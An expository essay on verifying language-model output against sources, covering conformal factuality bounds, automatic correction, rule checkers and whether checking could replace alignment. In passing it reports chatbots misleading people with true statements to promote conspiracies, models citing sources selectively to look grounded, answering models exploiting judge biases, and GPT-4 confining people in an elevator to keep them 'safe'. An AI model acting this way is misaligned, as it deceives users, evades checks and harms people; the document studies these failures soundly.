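Sometimes the operator can't retry. Iyengar studied an AI agent that repairs software and gets one attempt at each task. Discarding the repairs that a language model judged unlikely to work cut the share of completed tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded repairs were good and the agent had nothing to replace them with. A missing repair counts the same as a broken one under this measure, so a company that would rather have no repair than a broken one might still want the filter.

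Another option is to collect several answers and pick the best, without a fixed pass mark. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare agents' attempts at the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench V2. At least one system on the benchmark's leaderboard had succeeded on each of 98.9% of the tasks. The system that picked among attempts succeeded on 86.5%, possibly with a smaller pool to choose from. That was a record at publication, but it still left many good attempts unused.

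These studies cover code, mathematics and agents' tasks, where a checker runs tests or judges a solution without looking up a source. An advantage of source checking is that the operator can give the model new information between attempts. Baek and colleagues' system does this by running a new search after a failed check. A model that always gets the Pellorin limit wrong from memory might well get it right when given the leaflet.

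### Correcting the answer automatically

The operator can also have a second program edit the answer. This goes further than filtering, because users may receive sentences that the original model would never have written.

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential system of this kind. The system uses a language model to write questions about a finished text, such as "How often do your nostrils switch?", and searches the web for each one. The model then checks whether the text and the best search result imply the same answer. If they disagree, the model makes the smallest edit that would make the text agree with the search result, and the system discards any edit that changes too much.

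Human raters judged what share of sentences the evidence fully supported before and after editing, and whether the edited text kept the original's intent:

| Text | Supported before | Supported after | Intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

More than half the sentences in each group were still unsupported afterwards, partly because RARR tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. Some of these claims are too obvious to need a source, but others are inventions it should have removed. An older editor called EFEC raised the share of supported sentences in the first group to 48.3%, but kept the intent of only 16% of the texts, often because it shrank a whole passage to one sentence. Gao and colleagues point out that an editor could reach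 100% support by replacing the answer with a document.

RARR also introduced errors. One text correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. The search found a page advertising the series on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and the system changed NBC to MeTV. Another text claimed that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand, and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged. A checker that tested each claim separately would approve the new number and would not detect that the conclusion no longer followed.

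More recent systems correct smaller pieces of text. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes a system that breaks an answer into single facts, has a critic assess each one, and uses this feedback to revise the answer. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) describes a method that blanks out only the doubtful words and has a language model fill the gaps using retrieved evidence. This should make it harder for the model to rewrite a whole passage, but a misleading search result could still lead it to fill a gap with wrong information.

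In some fields, the checker can return the correct value when a claim fails. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a verifier that does this by comparing claims with structured databases and the laws of physics. The paper's subtitle identifies detection as the bottleneck, which makes sense because a wrong number is easy to replace once the verifier has found it.

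Many systems repeat the check after each correction and stop when nothing fails. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) warns that an answer that passes may still be wrong. The study counts "phantom refutations", its term for correct claims that the checker rejected and the system then rewrote. For example, if the Pellorin chatbot correctly told a user to stop after five days, a checker with the outdated leaflet would reject the claim, the editor would change five to ten, and the next check would find nothing wrong.

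Whether correction helps overall depends on what share of the flagged claims are false. Suppose an editor fixes 60% of the real errors it receives and spoils 20% of the true claims. In the first base-rate example, it would fix 48 of the 80 false claims it received and spoil 9 of the 45 true ones. At the rates in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, it would fix 621 of 1,035 unsupported claims and spoil 310 of 1,549 sound ones. With the better model, which makes only 10 false claims in 1,000, it would fix about 5 of the 8 false claims it received and spoil 10 of about 50 true ones, leaving the answers worse than without correction.

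## What each approach can guarantee

The error rates so far describe answers that people have already tested, or examples with assumed numbers. A hospital that wants to put a chatbot in front of patients needs some assurance about answers nobody has seen yet. Such assurances come in four kinds:

| Assurance | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measured average | 4% of answers in a test contained a false claim | Patients may ask harder questions than the testers did |
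| Bound on the average error rate | At most 10% of answers will contain a false claim | The errors may all concern one rarely used drug |
| Bound for each kind of question | At most 10% of answers about each listed drug will contain a false claim | A particular patient may get one of the wrong answers |
| Certainty about one answer | The words quoted in this answer are in the leaflet | The leaflet may be wrong |

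RLHF's objective does not limit how often the trained model states something false, so developers have to test the model to measure the average rate. Ordinary checkers don't guarantee a limit on their errors either. A checker might catch 78% of the unsupported claims on a benchmark, but that figure may not hold for a hospital's questions and documents.

A good test can also put an upper bound on the error rate. If an evaluator draws 300 answers at random from the chatbot's real traffic and finds no false claim in any of them, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such answers contain one. But if the test finds false claims in 40% of answers, the hospital still has to find a way to lower that rate. With conformal factuality, the operator chooses the error rate first, and the method calculates how strict the checker must be to meet it.

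### How conformal factuality works

Mohri and Hashimoto adapted the method from conformal prediction, an older statistical technique for putting error rates on the output of any predictor. The operator needs calibration answers, which are past answers whose claims somebody has labelled as true or false.

1. Split each calibration answer into claims, and give every claim a score that should be higher when the claim is more likely to be true.
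2. For each calibration answer, find the lowest safe threshold. If the filter keeps only claims that score above it, everything it keeps is true, and this stays so at any higher threshold.
3. Sort these thresholds from smallest to largest and pick the *k*-th, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here *n* is the number of calibration answers and α is the error rate the operator will accept.
4. In every new answer, delete the claims that do not score above the chosen threshold, and join the rest into a text.

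Suppose one calibration answer about the invented painkiller Pellorin made these claims:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the tablets with food | 0.95 | Yes |
| You can take up to four tablets a day | 0.70 | No |
| Pellorin also comes as a syrup | 0.60 | Yes |
| You can take it for ten days without seeing a doctor | 0.40 | No |

The lowest safe threshold is 0.70, the score of the highest-scoring false claim. At that threshold the filter keeps only the advice about food, so it also removes the true claim about the syrup. At 0.50 it would keep the claim about the syrup, but also the one about the overdose.

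The scores can come from a checker that compares claims with documents, but Mohri and Hashimoto mostly scored each claim by having GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counting how many repeated it. In that version, outside knowledge comes in only through the labels on the calibration answers. The guarantee holds for any score, even a random one, but a bad score makes the filter delete many true claims along with the false ones.

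With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error target, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the operator uses the 90th smallest threshold. The guarantee depends on how the new answer's own lowest safe threshold, which is unknown, ranks alongside the 99 old ones. It assumes that the 100 answers are exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from the same pool of questions, answered by the same model, meet this condition. The new answer's threshold is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, from smallest to largest, if the operator breaks ties at random.

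If the new answer's threshold is among the 90 smallest of the 100, at most 89 calibration thresholds lie below it. The 90th smallest calibration threshold is then at least as high, so it is safe for the new answer. The chance of this is 90 in 100. In general, the chance is *k*/(*n* + 1). Because *k* was rounded up, this is at least 1 − α, and it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(*n* + 1).

This result holds regardless of how the model works or what the questions are about. But a strict target needs many labels, because *k* cannot be larger than *n*. Nine calibration answers are enough for a 10% error target, while a 0.1% target takes at least 999. With fewer, the operator can meet the target only by returning nothing.

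The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With one particular set of 99, the true rate is typically within about three percentage points of 90%, but it has about a 6% chance of being below 85%. Mohri and Hashimoto saw more variation when they repeatedly split 50 labelled answers in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The measured rates had a standard deviation of about nine points, though some of that must have come from the small size of the test halves.

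Their results with GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest. An answer counted as correct only if every claim left in it was correct:

| Task | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies from FActScore | 30% | 80% |
| Search-engine questions (Natural Questions) | 78% | 93% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 75% | 95% |

The gain on biographies required removing about half of the claims, and the gain on search-engine questions required removing about a quarter. On mathematics, removing roughly a tenth of the steps raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points. One original biography described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a Romanian activist, party member and historian of the Middle Ages. The filtered version gave his years of birth and death and described him as a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia.

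Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, using Google, after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They labelled 50 answers per task, enough to test the method but too few to estimate the percentages precisely.

### An average can hide the worst cases

Suppose nine in ten of the questions put to a hospital's chatbot are about common drugs, and the rest are about one rare drug. If the filtered answers about common drugs are always right, the chatbot can meet a 90% accuracy target exactly even though patients who take the rare drug never get a correct answer about it.

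Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found a milder version of this problem. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and grouped the people by how many views their pages got in a month. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with page popularity. The least popular group made up only 1.5% of the people, so even if the model had been wrong about all of them, the overall error rate would hardly have changed.

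Their remedy is a bound for each group:

P(the filtered answer is acceptable | the question is in group *G*) = 1 − α, for every group *G* on a list

The simplest way to get such a bound is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. Cherian and colleagues instead fit one statistical model that predicts the threshold from features of the question and answer. Their method also works when groups overlap, such as "questions about doses" and "questions about children". In the biographies, it kept the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

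However, someone has to list the groups in advance. If the chatbot does badly on questions from people who take blood thinners and nobody has listed them as a group, the bound does not cover them. Each group also needs its own labelled answers. Without strong assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual question. A calibration set will almost never contain the exact question a new user asks, so it can't show how well the model answers that question, and only an empty output is certain to meet the target.

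Even the bounds for groups were difficult to meet. The main biography experiments allowed up to three false claims in an acceptable answer, because the scores were only weakly related to the truth and a stricter rule would have deleted too much. Medical answers also lost too much text. Meeting a 90% target required deleting nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Cherian and colleagues therefore developed a version that adjusts the promised probability for each question to keep at least 70% of the claims in most answers. This version kept almost all of the vaccine answer, with a stated 63% chance that it contained no false claim.

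Among answers with an adjusted probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% were free of false claims. Reporting this probability seems more honest than fixing it at 90% and returning an empty answer, but a patient who reads "63%" still has to decide whether to believe the answer. Better scores help more directly: by combining several scores, Cherian and colleagues kept 39% of the claims at a fixed 90% target, compared with 24% for the method of counting repeated claims.

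In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) let the threshold vary continuously with features of the question, because a single threshold is too lenient on hard questions and too strict on easy ones. Their method returns a set of candidate answers and still assumes exchangeability.

### The labels decide what "correct" means

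The proof depends only on how claims are labelled, not on whether they are true. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the labels can come from experts, crowd workers or an automatic fact checker. The guarantee is therefore that in at least 90% of answers, the labeller would have accepted every remaining claim.

If the labeller worked from Pellorin's 2021 leaflet, "ten days without seeing a doctor" counts as correct, although the manufacturer has since cut the limit to five. The filter may then pass this claim to every user without breaking its guarantee. Suppose the labeller would wrongly approve a false claim in 5% of delivered answers. Up to 15% of delivered answers could then contain a false claim, because the target permits 10% and the labeller's mistakes could add another 5%.

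Expert labels are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to label claims instead. In Cherian and colleagues' medical experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, which in many cases another language model had written. A model that has learned a common medical myth may both include it in an answer and label it correct. The guarantee would still hold for those labels, and nobody could detect the error from the mathematics alone.

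### Empty answers count as correct

An empty answer contains no false claims, so the method counts it as a success. Without this rule, the operator would have no safe option when every claim is doubtful. But the rule also means that a filter can reach any target by deleting enough claims.

The clearest evidence comes from Rehman and Yeh's *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). They filtered answers from systems that search a document collection up to three times, using what each search finds to write the next query. Across two models and three sets of questions, between 56% and 76% of answers were fully supported without filtering. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to between 96% and 97%, but deleted between 69% and 96% of all claims.

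For OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, the results on two of the question sets differ sharply:

| Target | Natural Questions: answers not empty | Of those, fully supported | TriviaQA: answers not empty | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 70% | 93% | 81% |
| 90% | 32% | 74% | 78% | 90% |
| 95% | 10% | 72% | 48% | 95% |

A stricter target made the surviving answers more reliable on the trivia questions, but on Natural Questions it only made them rarer. Natural Questions users who got an answer at the 95% target were about as likely to get an unsupported claim as those at the 80% target. The table's figure of 72% overstates reliability at the strictest setting. Of every 1,000 answers, about 903 were empty, 61 had content and were fully supported, and 36 contained an unsupported claim, so about 63% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. The 72% is presumably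 higher because Rehman and Yeh averaged percentages over 100 ways of dividing the questions, including some with very few surviving answers.

The scores are a likely cause. They measured whether a claim resembled a retrieved document relevant to the question, and "up to four tablets a day" closely resembles "no more than three tablets in 24 hours". The study was small, with 60 questions per set, and each model labelled the claims in its own answers. Still, anyone who buys a system with a 95% guarantee should ask how many of its answers are empty and how reliable the others are. Chen and colleagues propose reporting both figures as standard and testing whether the filtered answer still contains enough to answer the question.

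Deletion can also do harm when it leaves part of an answer in place. If the chatbot had included the warning about blood thinners but the warning had scored poorly, the filter would have removed it, and the answer would still have counted as correct because every remaining claim was true. In mathematics, deletion can destroy an argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a solution works out the slope of a line in two ways. The filter deletes the second slope but keeps the next step, which begins "Setting these equal", although only one slope remains.

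Rubin-Toles and colleagues have a model map which steps depend on which, and keep a step only if they also keep the steps it depends on. Calibrating for this stricter standard, they reached 90% while retaining at least 80% of the claims, which suggests that the heavy losses elsewhere come partly from crude filtering. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes the larger change of calibrating which complete answers the system may draw from the model, with an explicit option to abstain. It reports more useful answers than claim-by-claim deletion at the same target.

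### When the new answers differ from the old ones

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. The proof requires the new answer to be drawn from the same pool as the calibration answers, and this stops being true if the hospital opens a children's ward or the developer replaces the model.

Chen and colleagues tested this on answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They calibrated the threshold once on that model's own answers and once on the labelled GPT-4 outputs from Mohri and Hashimoto. With the GPT-4 outputs, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some entailment-based scores still met the target, but only by deleting far more true claims, and their results differed with other models.

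In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones, which a language model had written to resemble the original model's mistakes. The more false claims they inserted, the further the share of correct answers fell below the target. They then put false claims into the calibration answers as well, to prepare the filter. When the calibration answers contained 10% false insertions and the new answers 25%, the filter still missed its target badly. When the proportions matched, it met the target, but many more answers came back empty. An operator would also have to know the proportion of false claims in new answers in advance, which seems unrealistic.

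A change in settings can matter even if the model is not replaced. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) describes tests on eight small models in which the questions stayed the same and only the settings changed. One setting was temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The other was quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Changing either could break the assumptions behind the guarantee, so tests with matching settings substantially overstated how reliable the system would be in use. A company that rents a model over the internet may not know when the provider changes such settings.

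Retries can also invalidate the guarantee. If an operator calibrates on first answers but later lets the model retry until an answer passes, users receive a different mix of answers from the one used for calibration. The proof covers retries only if the calibration answers went through the same retry process. It does not cover a user who rewords a question until the chatbot agrees, because the final question was not drawn at random from the pool.

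### What a lookup can establish

All the bounds so far allow some errors, but for a few narrow properties a checker can be certain about a single answer. If the chatbot puts words in quotation marks and attributes them to the leaflet, a program can search the leaflet for exactly those characters, and a match proves the words are there. This result does not depend on a sample of past answers, the topic, or which model wrote the answer. Similarly, a program can confirm that a cited court case is in the register by finding a record with the same name and number.

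Training cannot guarantee accurate quotation, because even a model that almost always copies correctly has a small chance of misquoting. But developers can train models to quote more, which allows a lookup in the reference documents to confirm more of each answer.

An exact search can guarantee only that the quoted words appear in the document. The invented leaflet contains the warning "Do not take more than three tablets in 24 hours". An answer could quote it as advising people to "take more than three tablets in 24 hours", and an exact search would find every character. Similarly, an accurate quotation from a real court judgment may come from the judge's summary of the losing side's argument, which the judge then rejected. To catch these errors, a checker has to judge what the passage means, and the accuracy of those judgements can only be measured on average, not guaranteed for each answer.

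Failing to find a quotation in the reference document proves less than finding it, because a genuine quotation might differ by a hyphen or a line break, or come from a newer edition. Programs usually ignore differences in formatting, which is sensible as long as they don't also ignore small words like "not" that change the meaning.

Other exact checks work the same way. A program can verify a sum, compare two dates in a database, or confirm every step of a proof in a formal language. The formal proof may still establish something different from what the answer claims in English.

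### A bound that holds against any strategy

A lookup cannot settle most claims, and a conformal guarantee fails when answers change. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) propose an intermediate guarantee that limits the chance of accepting each false claim, whatever the answering model does. They borrow the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

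In the main example, a language model generates a conference schedule along with a claim that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, then picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If one of 20 requirements fails, each random pick has a 1 in 20 chance of exposing the failure. A persuasive answer cannot lower that chance, because the model controls neither the pick nor the records.

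The evidence for a claim starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q*, where *q* is the highest possible chance that a false claim passes one check, here 0.95. One failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of a false acceptance she will tolerate. If δ is 5%, the evidence must reach 20.

This works because evidence for a false claim cannot grow on average. Each check multiplies the evidence by 1/*q* with probability at most *q* and otherwise reduces it to zero, so its expected value never rises above the starting value of 1. If it reached 20 in more than one review out of 20, its average would exceed 1. The argument holds even if the checks are not independent or the model adapts its replies to earlier questions.

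In the schedule example, however, the organiser would need 59 passes, when checking all 20 requirements once would settle the matter. Random checks are useful when each one is likely to expose an error. Suppose a reviewer has a report with thousands of claims and wants to reject it only if at least 5% of them lack support in the cited documents. Then 59 checks are enough, however long the report is. But the reviewer must judge each claim correctly, which ordinary checkers find difficult.

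Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes by the reviewer. If the reviewer carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*, the chance that a false claim passes a check is at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the limit for a perfect reviewer. A well-known random test for the multiplication of large tables of numbers exposes a false claim half the time. With such a test, a perfect reviewer needs five checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time needs six, and the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all six is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. At 99% accuracy, five checks are enough and the guaranteed chance is 95%. Extra checks therefore protect against false claims, but they also reject more true ones unless the reviewer is very reliable.

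The bound also applies only to one review of one fixed claim. If a model can submit ten different false claims, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted could be as high as 40%.

A language model could do the checking only if someone can limit its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the answering model uses. A benchmark score doesn't establish such a limit. Zhang and colleagues note that language-model judges tend to favour answers because of their length or position, or because the judge wrote them, and an answering model could exploit this. They ran simulations in which one model questioned another about difficult exam problems. The answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations do not show how reliable human reviewers would be.

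The method works only for tasks where someone can supply a check with a known chance of exposing an error. Filters for harmful content have a different limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some possible models and some standards of harm, no efficient filter outside the model can reliably tell harmful outputs from safe ones. A filter can still work where harm is easy to recognise.

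## Whether checking against sources could replace alignment

Suppose a company takes a capable model that nobody has trained to be honest or harmless, and delivers its answers only after a checker has compared them with good documents. If the checker worked well enough, the company might not need to care what the model tended to write. This argument for replacing alignment has four premises:

1. The failures that matter are false claims.
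2. A reference corpus exists that settles those claims.
3. The checker applies the corpus reliably.
4. Nothing the model produces reaches the world unchecked.

If all four are true, no failure that matters can reach anyone, whatever the model tends to write. They are nearly true for a narrow service. A bank's chatbot that only quotes interest rates can do little harm except by quoting a wrong rate, and a program can compare each figure with the bank's rate sheet before the customer sees it. For a general-purpose assistant, even the best current checkers make too many mistakes to be reliable, and the argument would still have gaps if they made none.

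### The advantages of checking

A company can check the answers of a model it can't retrain, and it may be able to keep the same checker when it changes models. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested this kind of reuse with small sets of programs that judge a model's output by fixed rules, without consulting documents. They developed the programs on answers from GPT-4.1 and then ran them unchanged on answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They scored the programs by F1, which is out of 100 and falls when the programs pass bad outputs or reject good ones. The best set for judging whether a model had followed instructions scored 81.5 on GPT-4.1 and 79.5 on Gemini. But the best set for judging requests to outside software fell from 96.4 to 74.3, so a company that switches models should test its checker again.

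Checkers are also easy to update, because the bank only has to replace one document when its rates change. *LPG* (2026) describes the same advantage in filters that read a written policy each time they judge a conversation, so they don't need retraining when the policy changes.

A checker can record each claim, the passage it was checked against and the verdict. If a bank's customer complains about an interest rate the model quoted, the bank can look up which document the checker relied on. A trained model's weights contain no record of why it gave a particular answer.

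### Harm without false claims

A good chemistry reference would support every claim in a correct recipe for a poison. If the model got a quantity wrong, a checker that rewrites failed claims would correct it and make the recipe work. The operator could remove dangerous documents from the corpus and block everything the checker marks "not found", but this would also block many harmless answers.

True claims can also persuade people of something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. When OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for the theory and was free to lie, average belief rose by 11.9 points. In another experiment, belief still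 rose by 4.55 points when the chatbot was told to argue for the theory using only accurate and truthful arguments. A separate fact-checking model rated only 5.9% of the chatbot's relevant claims in that experiment as false.

Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The chatbot could emphasise suggestive facts, omit their context, or put two true claims side by side so that they seem connected. They point out that fact-checkers can't flag individual claims that are technically accurate.

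The instruction to be accurate reduced the effect by roughly two-thirds, which suggests that removing false claims would help a lot. But part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the conspiracy at all, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the conspiracy, the effect was still 64% as large as without the instruction. A checker that only deleted false sentences might achieve no more than this smaller reduction, though nobody tested that directly. The few false claims that remained may also explain some of the effect.

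A checker could also judge an argument's conclusion. The researchers' fact-checking model rated 91% of the conspiracy theories themselves as false, so a chatbot that stated one outright would usually fail the check. But a chatbot can leave readers to draw the conclusion. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, describes how a model can cite real sources selectively or quote them out of context to make its reasoning look well grounded.

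In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models that they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the conspiracy theories, as instructed, in 88% to 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% and usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. Presumably its training accounts for much of this difference. A checker could still have caught many of the other three models' claims for the theories, since 41% to 89% of them were false. But it would have caught much less from a model that misled people while making few false claims.

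Some harmful answers contain hardly any factual claims. A chatbot might advise a user to put all her savings into her brother's restaurant, or tell a student that his essay is an embarrassment. A checker could verify basic facts about the restaurant or the essay, but reference documents won't show that the advice is reckless or the remark cruel. If the chatbot says that eating meat is wrong, the documents may include philosophers' arguments, but they cannot settle the question.

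### Using written rules as the corpus

Someone who thinks checking could replace alignment can reply that the reference documents can include rules. The operator could add "Do not insult the user" and "Do not give instructions for making weapons" to the corpus, and the checker could then judge whether each answer complies.

Checking against sources works best for rules about definite facts, such as when a customer can get a refund. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reports that another page of the airline's website contradicted this, and that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. According to the tribunal's decision, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading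 words" but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. A checker that compared the chatbot's answers with the website could probably have caught the error.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a service that Amazon's cloud division sells for checking answers against such rules. A language model first translates the written policy into variables, such as whether it is low season, and logical rules that connect them. An expert can correct this translation. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the question and answer into the same variables. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical rules, then determines whether the answer follows from the policy, contradicts it, or does neither.

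In one example, a park charges $50, or 75% of that in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and everyone pays 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in low season, and the chatbot tells her she can't. The obvious calculation gives $35.75, which is more than she has. But the park also sells credits for 60 cents that each cover a dollar of the fee, and anyone who uses them gets a discount of only 25%. With 15 credits, the visit costs her $35.34. The solver found this possibility and did not approve the answer, while two older Claude models judged it correct.

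The service is very cautious, as An and colleagues' own test results show:

| Checker | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service | 169 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 |

The service's reported "soundness" of 99.4% is the share of all its decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. Of the 179 answers it approved, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.3% for Sonnet 4.5. It approved far fewer wrong answers than Sonnet 4.5, but mostly because it approved so few answers overall.

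A checker could also work out the right answer from the rules and compare it with the chatbot's. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to translate policies into logic and smaller open models to extract the facts from each question. On 300 questions about airline charges, three of the four small models got between 94% and 100% right. When the models read the policy and answered by themselves, none got more than 38% right.

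On income tax, the logical method was right only 31% of the time. All four models had the same score, so the problem was probably in their shared translation of the tax rules. Even the airline's rules needed some interpretation, because they did not specify which bag travelled free and so allowed more than one result for 94 of the 300 questions. Nair and colleagues told the program to choose the cheapest option, which an airline might not have done.

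Translating a workplace conduct policy into logic had no consistent advantage over the other method, and both were right about 95% of the time. The rules were simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of alcohol. With either method, a language model still has to decide whether the rule fits what happened, which is the difficult part.

Rule checking can nevertheless catch dangerous answers that source checking would pass. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji and Wang, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to estimate whether the facts that matter under a safety policy hold, and then applies explicit rules to those estimates. The system reduced unsafe compliance with harmful requests from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% when a language model made the whole judgement. But it also refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 5.2% for the language model.

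A duty to be fair is harder to check than a refund rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 principles drawn from those Anthropic uses for its Claude models. One principle required the reply to recognise a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The models' verdicts on it differed in more than 85% of conversations. For 20 of the 56 principles, the verdicts differed in more than half of the conversations.

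Counting one dissenting model out of five as disagreement sets a low bar, and some of the disputes were probably about relevance. For example, it is unclear whether a reply about a spreadsheet formula has to recognise a right to fair treatment. The checker still has to decide, and the wording of the principle doesn't settle the question. He and colleagues found that telling the models how to interpret a rule, such as narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement. But someone has to choose the method of interpretation, and five models can agree on a bad reading.

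A model can cause harm by misinterpreting a rule it was given. He et al. put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator and gave it Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. When told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus and that a couple wanted to go to the lobby, the model locked the couple in the elevator to keep them safe.

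Written rules therefore extend what a checker can cover, but the checker has to be able to recognise an insult, a danger or unfair treatment. Language models get much of this ability from training on human judgements, so the developer still has to align the checker's model. Rules also can't help much if the original model rarely writes an acceptable answer, because most retries will fail too. Training from written principles, which Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, has the same problems of interpretation, so those problems are not a reason to prefer training over checking.

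### Errors and gaps in the corpus

Even a large and widely read corpus can contain contradictions. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) took 700 random facts from English Wikipedia and used a language model to search for facts that conflicted with them. People confirmed contradictions for 23 of the 700, or 3.3%. The margin of error is 1.7 percentage points, but the true rate is probably higher than 3.3% because the search could miss contradictions.

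Reference documents sometimes contradict each other. For example, a French nobleman born in 1492 received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dates the title to 1492. A checker that found the table first would reject the correct date. Such conflicts also affect the datasets that researchers use to develop checkers. In FEVEROUS, one of these datasets, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. A checker could be marked wrong on these claims for giving an equally defensible verdict.

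Retracted research can remain in a corpus for years. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers. Editors had added about half of them before the retraction, and another fifth afterwards without a warning in the text. These citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before an editor removed them or added a visible warning. Citations of papers with more academic citations took longer to correct, perhaps because editors hesitated to challenge those papers. Retracted papers are rare among the roughly 1.6 million that Wikipedia cites, but when a user asks about the subject of one, a checker that relies on Wikipedia could mark a false claim as "supported".

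Legal questions raise a different problem with dates. A tenant who asks in March about a rent increase in January may need the law as it stood in January. If legislators changed it in February, a checker with only the current statute would give the wrong verdict. Keeping old versions, as audits also require, would help only if the checker could work out which date matters.

Some errors in a corpus are deliberate. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research on hoax articles that people wrote to deceive Wikipedia's readers. Anyone who knows which websites a checker uses has a motive to plant claims there. Machine-written text could also add errors by accident. If a chatbot makes up a date and a website publishes it, the operator may later add that website to the corpus, and the checker will then mark the made-up date as supported.

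Many questions also have no answer in any document. A user may want to know whether her startup will succeed, or how two medicines interact when nobody has studied them together. Blocking every unsupported claim would prevent the chatbot from offering even a careful estimate. If the operator allows such claims, the user depends on how the model was trained to handle uncertainty.

### Who chooses the corpus

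Suppose one country's health authority recommends a screening test from age 40 and another's recommends it from 50. A hospital can follow its own country's advice, but a chatbot with users in both countries has no obvious default. Courts often resolve conflicts by ranking the sources of law. In the United States, as He and colleagues note, federal law takes precedence over conflicting state law. An operator could rank documents similarly, but no higher authority ranks the two health authorities.

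The operator could instead include both recommendations and have the checker report that one supports the claim and the other contradicts it. That would be more informative, but the operator would still have to decide whether to deliver the answer. A good reply would explain the disagreement and ask where the user lives, and a model is more likely to write one if it has been trained to.

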